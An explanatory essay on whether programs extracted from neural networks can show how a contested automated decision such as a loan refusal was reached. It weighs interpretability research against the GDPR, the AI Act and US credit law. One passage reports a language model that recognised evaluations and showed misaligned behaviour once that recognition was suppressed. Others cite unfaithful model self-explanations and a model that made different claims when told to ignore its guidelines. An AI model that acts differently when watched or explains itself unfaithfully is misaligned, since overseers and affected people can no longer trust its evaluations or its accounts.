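# Programs extracted from neural networks as evidence of how a decision was reached

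## Extracted programs and the decisions they are meant to explain

An extracted program is readable code, or a set of written rules, that someone derives from a trained neural network and offers as an account of what the network computes. The network itself consists of numbers, often millions or billions of them, and a person whom a bank or agency turns down based on its output cannot find the reason by reading them. If a short program gives the same answers, a judge, a regulator or the affected person can go through it line by line. But a program and a network can compute the same answers in different ways, so whether the program shows how the network reached a contested decision depends on the network's internal computation as well as its output.

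### What a trained network is

A neural network is a long calculation. It takes numbers that describe a case (the inputs), multiplies and adds them through several layers, and produces one or more numbers (the output). The multipliers are called weights, and a training procedure ordinarily sets them. The procedure starts from more or less random values, compares the network's outputs with the wanted answers on a large set of past examples, and repeatedly adjusts each weight a little to reduce the error. After training, the weights stay the same for every case. The values the network computes while processing a case are called its activations, and they differ from one case to the next.

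An invented lender makes this concrete. Its network receives two facts about each applicant, unpaid debt and a house move in the past year, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Between input and output sit two hidden units, places in the network that each hold one activation. The debt unit takes the value 1 if the applicant has unpaid debt, and the move unit takes the value 1 if the applicant has moved. The output is a score:

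score = 0 × (debt unit) + 1 × (move unit)

The 0 and the 1 are weights learned in training. The lender refuses anyone who scores above a decision threshold of 0.5, so it refuses everyone who moved in the past year and nobody else.

A hidden unit in this network carries the debt fact, but the fact has no effect on the answer. An expert who looked only for traces of debt among the activations would find them and might conclude that the network relies on debt. Researchers often train small classifiers, called probes, to read a given fact off a network's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, warns that a successful probe on its own shows only that the fact is there to read. To learn whether the network uses the fact, researchers have to change the activations deliberately and see what happens to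 the output.

### Running code and learned rule

The source code written by the lender's engineers holds general instructions: multiply the inputs by the weights, add up the results, pass them to the next layer, and compare the final score with the threshold. It does not contain the refusal rule, though a court might reasonably expect it to. If the two weights in the formula above were swapped, the same code would run a network that refuses everyone with unpaid debt, and house moves would not affect its decisions.

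Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, ran a much larger version of that swap as a control in an experiment on whether a language model can read weights. Ahmed trained a network of about 127,000 weights to sort small photographs into ten classes, and it classified 82.36% of the test images correctly. Ahmed then shuffled the numbers within each of the network's 22 arrays, leaving the arrays' shapes and the formulas for the layers unchanged. Accuracy fell to 7.78%, a little below the 10% expected from guessing. Everything a programmer had written was still in place, so whatever the network had learned must have been in the arrangement of the weights.

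The lender's engineers could explain the rule in ordinary software, but they can't simply do so for a neural network. Barez and colleagues write that people "specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) add in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need only design the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. The weights would help an expert, because together with the code they completely determine the calculation. Anyone can read the rule from two weights, but someone has to convert 127,000 of them into a form that people can read.

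### What counts as an extracted program

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) on tasks such as finding the most frequent character in a string. They extracted a three-line program from the network trained on that task, which tallies the characters and outputs the one with the highest tally. To get it, they translated the whole network into code and then removed whatever made little difference to the answers. They checked the result by measuring match accuracy, also known as fidelity or output agreement, which is the share of a stated set of inputs on which the program and the network give the same answer.

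A simpler model fitted to imitate a network can look just like an extracted program. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a 2026 survey, calls such a model a surrogate and describes a decision tree or rule list trained to approximate a "teacher" network. TREPAN, an early method of this kind for neural networks, dates from 1995. A surrogate can be fitted without examining the network's internals, by putting cases into the teacher and using its answers as training data. Some methods require more than a close fit and demand the same answer as the teacher on every input in the domain of interest, but even this standard concerns only answers. An extracted program has a better claim to describe the network's internal workings only to the extent that its maker derived it from those workings and tested it against them. If all the tests concerned outputs,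 the program deserves about as much trust as a surrogate with the same score, however it was made.

A circuit, by contrast, is taken from inside the network. It is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers say produces a behaviour. In the lender's network, the circuit for refusals runs from the move input through the move unit to the output, and it is easy to get from there to "refuse if moved". This step is harder in a real network, because a diagram of which components pass information to which others does not show what they compute. Huang and colleagues add that circuits usually hold for one input length and one input template, whereas a program can cover inputs of any length. A circuit may also be incomplete because, as Barez and colleagues point out, an analysis can identify a pathway that affects the output and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

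If the lender used a language model, it could also ask the system for its reasons, which is easy and provides some useful information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, collected decisions and explanations from 18 language models on cases such as heart disease and staff turnover. Other models then predicted what the first model would decide in a slightly different case. They made 11% to 37% fewer errors when they were given the explanation. However, 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

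Researchers disagree about how much a language model can report about its own workings. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs, so genuine introspection is unlikely. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its behaviour than those of other models, even stronger ones, which they take as a sign of some self-knowledge. This disagreement matters less than it may seem for a disputed decision, because their test measures how well an explanation predicts behaviour. An explanation could do well on the test and still omit or misdescribe the steps that led to the answer. The overview *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes plausible explanations, which persuade people, from faithful ones, which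 accurately reflect the reasoning that produced the output.

### The right answer for a reason the network did not use

Readable code can also be plausible but unfaithful, as the hypothetical case of the lender illustrates. The lender has records of 1,000 past applicants. It refused the disputed applicant, who had unpaid debt and had moved in the past year. When asked why, the lender offers program P, "refuse if debt", and the applicant's expert responds with program Q, "refuse if moved".

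| Facts about the applicant | Past applicants | Network | P: "refuse if debt" | Q: "refuse if moved" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt and move (as in the disputed decision) | 180 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Neither | 800 | accept | accept | accept |
| Move only | 20 | refuse | accept | refuse |
| Debt only | 0 | accept | refuse | accept |

P gives the right answer for the disputed applicant. It also gives the right answer for the great majority of past applicants, because everyone in these records with unpaid debt had also moved. But the debt played no part in the refusal. An applicant who believed P would pay off the debt, apply again and be refused again, when they should have waited until a year had passed since the move. P also makes the lender look better than it should, because unpaid debt is an ordinary reason to refuse a loan and a change of address is a strange one.

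Q is a rival program, meaning that it differs from P but passes the same tests. If the only test is the disputed decision, both programs pass. Someone could tell them apart by checking the records of the 20 people who had moved and had no debt. Nobody in the records had debt but had not moved, so testing that case would require running the network on a made-up applicant.

Networks do learn unwelcome rules of this kind. Sharkey and colleagues cite image classifiers that recognised elephants by their skin texture rather than their shape, and others that identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. An extracted program that said "Answer fish if there is a fish in the picture" would agree with such a fish classifier on many photographs of anglers with their catch, but would give the wrong reason for its answers.

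Even a program that agrees with the network on every possible input can differ from it in its steps. The standard example is addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 gives 2. People would add the numbers and carry. A small transformer trained on this task learned a method based on the Fourier transform, which works with waves. According to Sharkey and colleagues, the researchers who trained it understood this only in retrospect. Larger models seem to do something similar. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a helix, and they propose that the models add by manipulating these helices. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes an addition module in the language model Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations of numbers. The program "a + b" would give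 the correct sums without describing any of these methods.

For sums, this mismatch in steps probably doesn't matter outside a laboratory, since "it adds the two numbers" is a perfectly good explanation of a total on an invoice. P is worse than "a + b" because its outputs differ from those of the lender's network for some real people. Still, the addition cases show that a program can match a network's outputs perfectly without matching its steps. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes the general point that agreement in behaviour establishes nothing about agreement in structure. Its argument concerns a scientific model and the phenomenon it tracks, but it applies to a program and a network without much change. P lacks faithfulness to the mechanism, which a program has when its intermediate steps correspond to steps that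 the network carries out and its outputs match the network's.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, give the most exact demonstration that systems with the same behavior can work differently inside. They built two small systems, one with feedback loops and one a simple chain, whose outputs at a chosen delay have the same probabilities for every input. No number of trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay can distinguish the two, but recordings from a single internal unit can do so within a few dozen trials. They designed the pair for this purpose, so it shows that such cases are possible, but not how common they are. They also examined 30 networks that had learned to report, with 100% accuracy, whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. Two hidden units were enough to carry the answer in ten of the networks, while nineteen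 needed three and one needed four. This variation is limited evidence that the networks had different reasons for their answers, because two networks can spread the same rule over different numbers of units, and programs extracted from them would then rightly show no difference.

In the lender's case, the truth is known in advance because the weight on the debt unit was set to 0. That is not so for real networks, and researchers have so far extracted complete programs mainly from small ones. Huang and colleagues worked with small transformers on artificial tasks and think it unlikely that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, report Python code that matched a game-playing network in all 49,189 game states they tested, but a language model had written that network's weights directly,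 without training. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) reports partial results for larger language models. It replaces individual attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, with short programs and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. None of these three studies extracted a program from a network that makes decisions about people.

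## What the law asks of an explanation of an automated decision

European and American law give people several ways to demand reasons for an automated decision. None of the main provisions mentions extracted programs, so such a program has to meet the same requirements as any other explanation. How much it can help depends on what the person disputes.

### Four questions about one refusal

The invented lender's network refuses everyone who moved house in the past year. Suppose the refused applicant replies that they never moved and that the lender's address records are wrong. An extracted program can't settle this dispute about the input facts, because a good program would produce the same refusal from the same wrong address. At most, the applicant could learn from it that the address record is worth checking and the debt record isn't.

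The applicant may instead accept the facts and ask which of them produced the refusal. P ("refuse if debt") and Q ("refuse if moved") both correctly predict the refusal, but they imply different answers to this question. An extracted program is most useful for answering questions of this kind.

A third kind of dispute concerns factors that the lender may not use, such as ethnic origin, and facts that stand in for them. Q does not mention ethnic origin. But if applicants from an ethnic minority moved house twice as often as everyone else, a network that follows Q would refuse them twice as often. A regulator who read the program would know to look at house moves, but would still need data on who moves, and would then have to decide whether the law forbids the result.

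Finally, the applicant may want to know whether the result would have been different if, for instance, they had paid off the debt or waited a few months. The lender can answer this without an extracted program, by changing that fact and running the network again. With a program that matched the network, the lender could answer all such questions at once, and so could people without access to the network.

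Answering one of these questions can leave the others open. Even if the lender proved that its network counted only the house move, the applicant would still have a good complaint if the move never happened.

### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate the decision if a contract makes this necessary, the person explicitly consents or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can demand that a human intervene, give their own point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 also prohibits basing these decisions on specially protected data, such as ethnic origin or health, with narrow exceptions. Article 15(1)(h) lets the person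 ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment that an automated credit score counts as a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. This largely prevents a company that sells credit scores from avoiding these articles by arguing that it only supplies a number and that its customer, such as a bank or a phone company, makes the decision. The person can therefore ask the scoring company for an explanation. A program extracted from that company's network would explain the score, but perhaps not why the customer refused a contract, because the customer may have set its own minimum score.

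The main ruling on what the scoring company must explain is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her insufficiently creditworthy in an automated assessment. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score indicating very good credit.

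The Court held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, because people cannot effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. The explanation must therefore be concise, intelligible and in plain language. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, and the complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from meeting it. The company must make clear which of the person's data it used, and the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell them how far a change in those data would have changed the result.

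A list of 127,000 weights would plainly not be an adequate explanation. The three-line program that Huang and colleagues extracted is short enough, though most people would need it explained in words. A program that reproduced everything a large network does could be thousands of lines long, which would bring it close to the step-by-step description that the Court ruled out. A more complete program may therefore be better evidence but less suitable for a letter to a customer. The company could send the customer a summary and keep the full program for a court-appointed expert, but the expert would then also have to check that the summary matches the program.

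The words "actually applied" exclude P, since the debt made no difference. It is less clear whether they also require a program to follow the network's internal steps, but the explanation probably only has to be true about which data counted and what difference they made. The Court derived the right to an explanation from people's need to contest decisions, and it was willing to accept information about how changed facts would have affected the result, which reveals nothing about internal steps. On this reading, "It adds the two numbers" would be a lawful explanation of a network that adds by means of waves or circles. A program could then satisfy the GDPR without being faithful to the mechanism, and a company that can rerun its network may not need a program at all. However, the Court also spoke of a right to an explanation of "the functioning of the mechanism involved", which sounds like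 a demand for faithfulness to the mechanism. The judgment does not discuss neural networks, so another court could take a stricter view.

The Court treated errors in the input data as a separate matter. People can obtain their data under the general right of access in Article 15 and have mistakes corrected under Article 16.

### Checking an explanation that the company wants to keep secret

The information CK received seemed to contradict the refusal, and the Vienna court hearing her case wanted to know how anyone could check the information. The court-appointed expert thought Dun & Bradstreet should disclose the data it had used, the formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought the agency should list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's.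 Someone could then test whether the stated formula reproduces other people's scores, which would measure output agreement.

The CJEU required the agency to explain how it had arrived at the profile it actually used, and held that CK's right also covered an explanation of why that profile differed from the result she was given. But it did not grant her a general right to everything she would need to verify the explanation herself.

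The agency had also claimed that a trade secret protected it from saying more. The Court held that a company that claims this must give the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to information that includes other people's data. Austria had a rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court found that the GDPR precludes such a rule, because the authority or court must weigh each case individually.

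A lender therefore can't withhold information merely by declaring its network secret. But a court may not be able to use this procedure to obtain the weights, because the procedure covers information that the company owes to the person, and the Court cited EU guidelines under which this does not necessarily include the full algorithm. A data protection authority is better placed to obtain them, since Article 58 empowers it to get all the information it needs for its tasks. Someone who has neither the weights nor a way to run the network can only compare a program with whatever past decisions the company discloses.

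In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) argues that this lack of evidence is a bigger obstacle than the law recognises. An applicant may understand that the lender refused them for a short credit history and still be unable to show that the lender is wrong. Stewart collected 168 legal disputes about algorithmic decisions from 19 countries. In the disputes that had ended, challengers won 101 of the 109 cases in which they had at least partial access to evidence about the system, and 1 of the 11 in which they had none. The difference proves little about the effect of access, because only 11 cases lacked it, one researcher classified all the cases, and Stewart acknowledges that the difference almost certainly reflects selection. In six cases against online platforms, the complainants had full access but lost because US law shields platforms from liability.

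Stewart proposes a right to have the decision rerun with changed facts, without disclosure of the system's internals. This would answer the fourth question directly. For the simple lender it would also answer the second, since two runs, one without the debt and one without the move, would be enough to reveal P. With hundreds of inputs that affect one another, an applicant would hardly know which to change, but could use an extracted program to decide where to start.

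### What the AI Act adds, and from when

The EU's AI Act contains a second right to an explanation, which also covers decisions in which a person has the final say. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act, such as one used for credit scoring or recruitment, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right, so the GDPR will often apply instead to a fully automated refusal.

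An extracted program could supply only part of such an explanation. If a loan officer refuses a loan after looking at the network's score and the applicant's bank statements, the program may explain the score but not how much the officer relied on it. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 does not contain those words, but the CJEU drew much the same requirement from the GDPR and may well read Article 86 the same way.

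People probably cannot make much use of Article 86 yet. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual from the Austrian social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), gave its starting date as 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, did not change that date. But for the systems in Annex III, it postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and the main duties that come with them, to 2 December 2027. A lender could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that the legislators could have postponed this article too but did not.

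The lender has another argument, which looks stronger. The amended Article 111 exempts operators of high-risk systems from the AI Act if the systems were on the market or in use before the postponed rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts every credit-scoring system in use today. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends no later than 2 August 2030. For now, someone who wants an explanation is better off relying on the GDPR, which the AI Act leaves in force.

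Annex IV of the Act lists what the maker of a high-risk system must put in its technical documentation, so that national authorities and the bodies that certify such systems can assess whether the system complies with the Act. A refused applicant has no right to see this documentation. Point 2, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, covers "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the main design decisions, the system's optimisation goal, and "the relevance of the different parameters". In 2026 the European Union left the list unchanged but allowed small and medium-sized companies, and some larger ones, to use a simplified form. The duty to produce the documentation starts on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

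A program extracted from a whole network would be a good description of its "general logic". But the maker could probably also comply by describing the code its engineers wrote and the training goal, neither of which reveals what the network learned. "Parameters" is ambiguous too, because engineers use the word for weights, while a lawyer might take it to mean factors such as income and debt. Authorities would have to insist on the learned rule to get it. Even then, a filing might depend on who prepared it. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) found that Annex IV statements based on circuits from a small language model changed with the analyst's settings.

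Some regulators can ask for more than documents. The European Commission's AI Office, for example, can order companies to provide access to their AI systems and explain them, and can appoint independent experts. With enough access, these experts could try to extract a program from the network themselves. These powers mainly cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines, so a bank's own scoring network would normally fall outside them. Bodies that enforce equality law can obtain a system's documentation through the national market surveillance authority, and this documentation could help them in disputes about forbidden factors.

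### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American credit law requires less explanation than the GDPR but is more specific about what the lender must write. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex and age, and entitles a refused applicant to a statement of reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the statement must give the specific principal reasons. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, even if the applicant would not see how they relate to creditworthiness. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Stewart notes that applicants can dispute incorrect input facts separately, under the Fair Credit Reporting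 Act.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, published a circular in 2022 stating that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use algorithms too complex for them to understand. The bureau withdrew dozens of its guidance documents in May 2025, so anyone citing the circular should first confirm that it is still in effect. The duty comes from the Act and the regulation, so it does not depend on the circular.

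The invented lender could comply by writing "recent change of address". If it relied on P and wrote "unpaid debt", the notice would be false, even though P agrees with the network on 98% of past applicants. Regulation B requires the lender to name the right factors, but not to state a rule, describe internal steps or say what would have changed the result. A program may be more useful to an applicant trying to show that a notice is wrong than to the lender writing it. It also may not show which reasons were the principal ones. If the network refused only people who had both unpaid debt and a recent move, a perfect program would list the two conditions without ranking them, and the lender would have good grounds for naming both.

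## What an extracted program can claim, and what each claim assumes

When the lender offers P ("refuse if debt") as the explanation for the refusal, it could be making any of several claims, some much harder to prove than others. It may mean only that P gives the right answer in this case, or that the network itself checks for debt on the way to its answer. A court can't test the explanation until it knows which claim the lender is making and what result would disprove it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues more generally that a check is useless if the explanation could not fail it. It cites methods that produced the same explanations even after researchers had randomised the network's weights, so those explanations can't have depended on anything the network had learned.

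The table lists six claims, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | What it assumes | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The program reproduces this decision | The lender kept the applicant's data and the version of the network it used | The program gives a different answer for those data |
| It gives the network's outputs over a stated range of inputs | The tested cases represent the whole range | The two disagree within the range more often than the claim allows |
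| It predicts the output when facts are changed | The program still holds for the changed case, and whoever changes one fact knows which others change with it | The network, run on the changed facts, gives another answer |
| Its intermediate steps are the network's steps | Someone has fixed in advance which activations stand for which step | Changing those activations does not have the effect the program predicts |
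| Nothing outside the program affected the decision | The records cover the whole process, including people and other software | Changing something the program leaves out changes the decision |
| No materially different program does as well | The parties agree on the tests and on which differences matter, and someone has searched properly | Someone produces such a program |

The order is only rough. A program can follow the network's steps exactly and still leave out a loan officer who overrode the result.

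### From one decision to changed facts

P reproduces the disputed decision, but so would a program that refuses every applicant. P also agrees with the network on 98% of past applicants. The lender could raise that figure to 100% by excluding from the stated range the 20 people who had moved but had no debt, so it should have to justify the range it chooses.

P fails when someone changes the facts, because the network would refuse the applicant even without the debt. If a network always gives the same output for the same input, a program that matched it on every possible combination of facts would also be right about changed cases, since each is one of those combinations, but past records rarely contain them all.

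Changing one fact about an applicant in real life can change others that an edit to the data leaves fixed. An applicant who pays off a €5,000 debt, for example, may have €5,000 less in savings. If the network also uses savings, a prediction made by changing only the debt could be wrong even though the program describes the network correctly.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, warn that researchers often make stronger causal claims than their evidence supports. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, which has correlations at the bottom, the effects of deliberate changes in the middle, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different at the top. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one. P's 98% is a correlation, so it cannot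 by itself answer "Would you have accepted me without the debt?", which is a question from the top rung.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims about language models largely unverifiable without carefully controlled data. But they are mainly concerned with changes to activations, whose meaning is often unclear. The applicant's question is easier to answer, because we can rerun the decision without the debt.

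A program that correctly predicts the effect of changed facts can therefore be used to tell an applicant whether the result would have been different. It usually also shows which facts produced the refusal, but changing one fact at a time can mislead. Suppose the network refused everyone who had either unpaid debt or a recent move. If an applicant had both, removing only one would not change the result, so neither would seem to matter. The program "refuse if debt or moved" shows that either fact is enough for a refusal. None of the six claims helps an applicant who disputes a recorded fact, for example by saying that they never moved.

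### When the internal steps matter

Outputs can also settle some disputes about forbidden factors. If ethnic origin is one of the network's inputs, an expert can change it and see whether the output changes. To check a complaint that the network refuses members of a minority more often than others, the regulator needs the outputs and data on who belongs to the minority. Companies often don't collect such data, and *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) notes that an auditor may first have to infer the protected trait from available data.

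An applicant may instead allege that the network worked out their ethnic origin from other facts and used it against them. This is a claim about what happened between input and output. Suppose another invented lender has a network that receives three facts: a recent move, a rented home and a foreign bank account. It refuses everyone for whom at least two of them are true. Two programs give exactly these answers:

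- Program R counts how many of the three facts are true and refuses if the total is two or more.
- Program S first checks whether the applicant has both a recent move and a foreign bank account, and refuses if so. Otherwise it refuses anyone who rents and has one of the other two.

Suppose also that almost everyone in the area who has recently moved and has a foreign bank account belongs to one ethnic minority. The first check in S then amounts to a guess at ethnic origin, and S refuses people because of it. R contains no such guess, since any two of the facts give the same total. The programs give the same output for all eight possible combinations of facts, so testing outputs cannot show which program the network follows. A court would have to decide whether the guess is unlawful, but if the guess matters to its decision, it needs evidence about the network's internal steps.

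*Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) defines proxy use for such cases. It splits a program into a part that computes an intermediate value and a part that uses this value to produce the answer. The program uses a proxy if the value stands in for the protected trait and changing the value can change the answer. S meets this definition because switching the result of its first check from yes to no would make it accept a homeowner who recently moved and has a foreign account.

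*Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, the companion paper, makes clear that the definition depends on how the program is written. Rewriting S as R would remove the proxy from the code without changing the network. An extracted program is therefore evidence for or against an inferred trait only if the network itself carries out the program's steps. The companion paper left deep neural networks to future work.

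Testing an unusual input can sometimes show which of two explanations is right without examining the network's internals. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) discusses a translation system that may respond to gender directly or may use a person's profession as a proxy for it. Both explanations are reproducible, but they predict different outputs for unusual inputs. R and S always produce the same outputs, so no input can distinguish between them.

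### What it means for a network to follow a program

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a causal account of what would make it true that the network follows S rather than R. They treat the program and the network each as a set of variables that affect one another. An experimenter can fix a variable in either one at a chosen value and see what follows. The network implements the program if, under some translation between them, every such change to the program has a counterpart in the network with the same effects. They call this relation causal abstraction.

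One example is a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or neither does. The obvious program checks each pair for a match, then compares the two results. Researchers trained a neural network on the puzzle and looked for these two intermediate results inside it. They found them in weighted combinations of activations, but not in any group of individual units. An alignment map is the rule that specifies which activations stand for which variable of the program, and a claim about internal steps means little without one.

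The claim that a network follows a program also means little if any map is allowed. Geiger and colleagues discuss a 2025 theorem showing that, in that case, a network that gives the right outputs and meets a few other conditions, such as being large enough, implements every algorithm for the task. P would still fail because its outputs are wrong for some applicants, but a large enough network could count as following both R and S, the programs the court needs to tell apart. Anyone who claims that a network follows S should therefore have to say in advance what kinds of map they will accept. Researchers often allow only simple weighted combinations, as in the puzzle, although Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to vary between systems.

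Geiger and colleagues nevertheless keep the permissive definition as a minimum and add that a good explanation should also predict what the system will do with new inputs. In their view, one could hardly ask for more than the minimum when explaining one precisely defined behaviour of one system at one time, but people are rarely in that situation. A refused applicant is close to it, but the minimum would not be enough for an applicant who alleged that the network had guessed their ethnic origin, because it can't rule out either R or S.

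Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a stricter standard. They argue that a trained network already contains an explanation of its behaviour in the steps it uses to compute its answers, and that researchers should extract this explanation. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values also match the network's activations at each layer. R and S are both behaviourally faithful, so only the stricter standard could distinguish them.

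Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions for a valid mechanistic explanation:

- It explains the network itself rather than the wider system (model-level).
- It refers to things that really exist in the network, so a handy rule of thumb does not qualify (ontic).
- It traces an unbroken chain of causes from input to output (causal-mechanistic).
- It makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong (falsifiable).

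For the first lender's network, Q ("refuse if moved") can meet all four conditions if whoever extracted it identifies the move unit and traces its effect on the score. P is falsifiable, and the 20 applicants who had moved but had no debt falsify it. A surrogate fitted only to outputs fails the ontic condition unless someone then finds its steps in the network.

An extracted program will rarely match the network perfectly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that researchers can interpret a network only at a chosen level of precision, which depends on what they want the explanation for. In a dispute, a sensible level would be one where the remaining mismatch could not change the answer to the legal question.

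The model-level condition also shows why a perfect program for the network may not explain the decision. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that an explanation of a model can be insufficient when the model is part of a more complex system. A fixed rule might refuse some applicants before the network runs, or a loan officer might change the result afterwards. Claiming that nothing else affected the decision therefore requires records of the whole process. This claim matters for the American notice of refusal, which must name the factors the lender actually considered, whether or not the network used them.

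The claim that no materially different program does as well depends on what "materially different" means. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that interpretations can't be unique, because they depend on the chosen level of abstraction. Many differences between interpretations are harmless. For example, a version of R that adds the three facts one at a time tells an applicant the same thing as a version that adds them all at once. Two programs differ materially if they would lead the court to different answers. P and Q differ in this way, and so do R and S if the question is whether the network guessed the applicant's ethnic origin.

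*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two research groups that studied the same task and produced explanations of the same model that both appeared valid but proposed contradictory mechanisms. Choosing the simplest explanation does not always resolve such conflicts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that many incompatible circuits can remain after researchers select for both faithfulness and small size. One rival program is enough to refute a claim that an extracted program is unique, but failing to find one may only mean that the search was not thorough enough.

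### Whether prediction and control are enough

Some researchers prefer pursuing useful results to seeking a full account of a network's steps. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explains why it stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and now judges its work by measurable tasks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Nanda (2025), gives the example of Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's tests found no misaligned behaviour in the model, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a pattern linked to this recognition from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of roughly 8%. They did not need a program describing how the model recognises a test.

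Mayne and colleagues similarly define faithfulness by whether an explanation helps others predict the model's answers in similar cases. R and S are equally faithful by this definition.

This standard suits an applicant who wants to know whether paying off a debt would help. It is less suitable for finding out whether the network inferred someone's ethnic origin, because that is a claim about a step inside the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that testing claims of this kind requires causal evidence. Even successful control of a network's behavior is not enough to establish its mechanism. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, changing an activation in a chatbot changes how often it refuses harmful requests. This shows that the change works under the tested conditions, but not that researchers have found *the* mechanism for refusal.

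A pragmatist could argue that the law should ignore the difference between R and S because they refuse exactly the same people. That is a reasonable position on discrimination law, and a court might adopt it. But the difference could matter if the lender trained the network further, since two networks that give the same answers today may change in different ways. Geiger and colleagues say that people often want an explanation to predict, among other things, how a network will behave after further training. The DeepMind team is concerned with AI safety rather than legal disputes, and does not say that more ambitious work is useless.

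### A system's own account of its reasons

If the lender's system includes a language model, the lender may offer the model's own statement of its reasons, which is a different kind of evidence from an extracted program. An expert can test a program's predictions without trusting whoever wrote it, but a statement counts as testimony only if it has the right connection to what it describes.

In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) proposes two basic conditions for treating a machine's report about itself as testimony. The report must be about the system that produces it, and the state it describes must have helped cause the report. Someone who says "it's raining" gives evidence about the weather only if the weather is part of why they said it, so a recording of the same words is not evidence about today's weather.

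Šekrst studied the text that small language models generate about their own consciousness and traced its wording to their training texts. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in one collection of 383 billion tokens (word-sized pieces of text) used for initial training. It occurs about 2,664 times per billion tokens in the selected dialogues used to turn another model into an assistant. Of that assistant's 25 answers to a plain question, 23 were denials that it was conscious, but when it was told to ignore its guidelines, 19 of 25 were claims that it was conscious.

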